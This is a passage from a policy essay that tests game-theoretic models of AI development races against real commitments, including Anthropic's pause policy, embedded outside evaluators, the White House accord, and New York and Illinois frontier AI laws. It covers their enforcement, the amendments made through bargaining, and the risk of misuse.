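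A rule based on having a lead differs most from conditional safety when two developers are level. If both will work safely only with a clear lead, which is a much broader rule than Anthropic's policy on pauses, then both work unsafely, whereas two conditionally safe developers would both work safely. A rule based on the lead produces caution mainly when one developer is far ahead, and that developer may have little reason to cut corners anyway.

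Anthropic's delay to pretraining later in the year fits a policy of pausing when its lead is large enough, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if it were level with a rival or behind. Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic has such a lead, because that depends on models that competitors have not released.

The September 2026 exchange looks more like a safe first move that a rival then copied. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. Neither waited for a joint agreement to take effect. If the evaluators have enough access and may speak publicly, they could raise each company's confidence in the other, which players need in a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the same measure to make restraint easier to sustain.

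In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence that rivals will cooperate is not enough. The evaluators might reveal that a company was cutting corners, but the promise includes no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation. Han and colleagues suggest that a developer's public reputation could serve as a punishment. But sales at OpenAI and Anthropic grew rapidly after their security incidents, so it seems doubtful that customers would punish a developer in this way.

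The White House accord that six technology companies signed in the same month covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the commitment model, if there is no sanction for breaking an agreement, a developer that keeps it and one that cheats get the same payoffs as an always safe and an always unsafe developer, so the dilemma zone stays the same. The accord could still help by making audits normal before a law requires them.

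| Promise | What outsiders can observe | Sanction for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge in the commitment model | Every breach, by the next round | Loss of speed |
| Framework under state law | The published text and, in Illinois, redacted audits | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic's policy on pauses | A pause, but not the lead that justifies it | None in the promise itself |
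| Embedded evaluators | Their presence, and whatever they may publish | None in the promise itself |
| White House accord | Signatures, and any audits that companies publish | None in law |

State law could strengthen some of these promises. If a company's official framework includes a commitment to pause or to admit evaluators, breaking that commitment violates the law. But the law would enforce the commitment with its conditions, so a company that promised to pause only if it had a significant lead could still continue if it had no such lead.

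### Who writes the rules, and where do they apply?

In the race model, a regulator sets a rule and developers respond, whereas real developers and officials bargain over the rule before it exists. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version of the act with an annual independent audit. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

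Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the final act does not require an audit. The new maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

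Illinois lawmakers changed their bill too. Amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and trade secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to Rewind 93.5's local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that private citizens could not sue under the act. The report does not say who asked for the delay.

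To include this bargaining, a model would need another stage in which developers spend money to influence the rule. A leader that is already careful could gain from a rule that binds a laggard, while the laggard would want an exemption. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of whether the rule is strict or lax.

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The shared definitions support the first view, but the reporting deadlines and the audit duty differ, so a company that wants one policy for the whole country would have to follow the strictest rule on each point.

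Federal action could also replace or weaken the state rules. The Illinois text lets developers comply through an equivalent federal standard if one appears. IAPP reports that a White House order seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. A developer that expects a rule to disappear has less reason to spend money on obeying it. The race model instead assumes everyone knows that the rules will stay the same until the race ends.

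No US state can settle a race between countries. Both state texts exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so they leave out much of the military competition that the modellers mention. The texts may also be hard to enforce in practice against a foreign laboratory that keeps its models out of the American market.

### When one system runs in many races

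The article in The Conversation describes "hundreds" of AI races and recommends different rules for different timescales. Those rules are difficult to apply when one general-purpose model competes in many of the races. The same training run may produce a marketing assistant, a coding tool and a system that helps to build its successor. A regulator cannot apply the rule for long races to the marketing assistant and the rule for short races to the system that helps to build the successor while the company is still training the model.

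The EU's two sets of duties are a partial answer because one applies to the model and the other to its uses. Rules for uses can differ between markets, but the precautions in training have to suit the most dangerous race the company might enter with the model.

In the race model, only developers that skip precautions cause a disaster, but careful development may not prevent one either. The state laws also count expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk, and a model could provide such help even if its developer took every known precaution. If safe work carried a 10% chance of losing everything through misuse, and the speed advantage were 1.5, mutual safety in a short race would be better for developers only when unsafe work had a disaster probability above 40%, instead of 33%. Safe work would spread only when that probability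 was above 80%, instead of 78%.

The thresholds rise because caution now provides less protection, but this does not mean that society needs fewer rules. Misuse also calls for rules that the choice between safe and unsafe development does not represent, such as limits on who may use an AI model and security against theft.

Han and colleagues reply to objections of this kind that an idealised model serves to test reasoning, not to set policy, and the title of the 2020 paper describes the race as "idealised". This is a good defence of the paper, but it fits less well with an article that tells regulators which races to regulate first, or with Han's later section of "Lessons for AI governance policies".

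In the race model, a $3 million fine under the state laws would be too small to change behaviour when the prize is worth many billions. A legislator who expects such a fine to work has to explain which of the model's assumptions is wrong. One reasonable answer is that companies often obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, because their employees, directors and investors expect it, and the model leaves out this influence.
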